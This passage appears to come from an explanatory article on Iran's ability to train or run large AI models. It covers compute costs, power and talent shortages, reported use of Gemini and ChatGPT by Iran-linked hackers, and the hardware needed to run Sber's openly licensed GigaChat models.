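A thousand H100s, enough to train something like GigaChat 3 in three months, would cost about $30 million before servers, networking and smugglers' markups. The Iranian state could afford that, though it has more urgent uses for the money as it rebuilds after a war. It would also need a steady electricity supply, in a country with frequent power cuts, and a team that could keep the cluster running. Few people in Iran are likely to have run such a cluster before, and the engineering faculties that might train them have been losing professors for years.

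Iran is short of every input, which makes it hard to judge how much each shortage matters. Nobody can tell how good Iranian engineers would be at a large training run, because none has had the chips for one at home. Chips and electricity are the first limit on building an initial large model, since no amount of talent can replace them. Experienced people would be the next limit, and probably a tighter one than in Russia, because Iran has no equivalent of Sber's team, which has completed several large runs.

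### What Iranian hackers use

Iran's government can use foreign AI models without waiting for an Iranian one. Google reported in January 2025 that hackers linked to Iran were the heaviest users of its Gemini models among the state-backed groups it tracked. They used Gemini to research defence organisations and software flaws and to write material for their campaigns. A few months earlier, OpenAI reported that an Iranian group known for attacks on water systems was asking ChatGPT about industrial control equipment.

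American companies can see only what happens on their own services, so these reports don't cover models that Iranians have downloaded. If a hacking group runs an open Chinese model on its own machines, Google can't see that use, and no company can cut off the group's access to the model.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. According to Antipov, the eight-bit version of GigaChat 4 needs sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s. Sber's licence allows anyone to download the model. Sber released a smaller model alongside it, with 37 billion parameters and a more restrictive licence, that fits on one H100. An Iranian agency with a few dozen smuggled chips could therefore run a model that would take a thousand such chips several months to train, and replace it whenever a better one came out in China.
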